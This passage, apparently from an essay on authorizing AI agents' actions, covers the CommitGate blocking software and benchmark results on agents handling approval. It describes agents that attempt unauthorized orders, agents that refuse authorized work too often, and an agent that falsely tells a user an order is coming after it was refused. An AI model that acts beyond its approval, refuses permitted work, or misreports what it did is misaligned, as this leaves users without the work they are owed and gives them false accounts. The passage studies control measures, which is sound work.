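A third remedy is software that stops the agent from doing anything invalid. *RAMPART* (2026) distinguishes between telling an agent not to use a tool and removing the tool. Santos-Grueiro's program, CommitGate, checks each action just before it takes effect. It requires a live approval for exactly that action, based on facts that are still current.

A *single* approval must meet all of these conditions. Suppose Lena approves the monitors at 600 euros. The price rises to 700, and she approves the new price but then withdraws that second approval. The first approval is still live, and the second contains the current price, so a program that checked these two points separately would let the order through. CommitGate would refuse the order because no live approval covers a price of 700 euros.

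Santos-Grueiro found that the program prevented unauthorised changes and typically added less than a millisecond to each action. This suggests an attractive division of labour in which the software applies the constitutive rules and the agent only needs to be able to follow regulative ones. The agent attempts what people ask for and stops when the software blocks it.

In Pia's case, the division leaves some work undone.

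| What happens | What the blocking software does | What the agent still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Marek writes "approved!" and the agent tries to order | Refuses the order | That it needs an entry from Lena |
| Lena makes the entry, but the agent doesn't order | Nothing | That it now has approval |
| After a refusal, the agent tells Pia that the monitors are coming | Nothing, unless it also checks messages | That the firm has not ordered them |

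Siu and colleagues measured something like the second case. They calculated that blocking every unauthorised act in their test would raise the share of pairs that models pass from 49% to only 63%. The remaining failures were authorised requests that the models hadn't completed, which blocking can't fix.

The 63% comes from runs in which the models didn't know about any blocking software, so it doesn't clearly refute the claim. An agent that knew it could safely try might refuse less often. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised requests and refused only 32% of unauthorised ones. With perfect blocking, it would pass 79% of pairs and outperform four cautious models that refused nearly all unauthorised requests but completed only 33% to 61% of authorised ones. For acts that the software checks, a reckless agent with reliable blocking can therefore be more useful than a careful one.

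The claim is weaker for what agents do after a refusal. In 42 of Santos-Grueiro's protected runs for each model, the agent could still regain valid authority, for example by renewing a condition that had changed. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 16 and Qwen in 9. GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models did better in a separate coding experiment. After the software refused a public release, they published the program to a test site, for which they had separate approval, in 11 of 12 runs, though their instructions had named that site as the fallback. Without such help, an agent that knows only that the purchasing system has refused its order may try again or ask Marek to repeat himself, while an agent that knows what approval is will ask Lena.

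The designers also have to tell the software what counts as what. If Lena shares her budget with a colleague, they must decide whether an order needs approval from both of them or just one. *SARC* (2026) recommends requiring everyone's approval unless the designers have stated otherwise. Santos-Grueiro makes no guarantee about facts that the designers leave out or actions that bypass the check.

Much of what an agent does with words bypasses such a check. Air Canada's chatbot caused the dispute with Moffatt just by giving him a wrong answer. The software at Pia's firm may correctly refuse the order for her monitors, but if the agent then tells her the monitors are on their way, she will wait for something nobody has bought.
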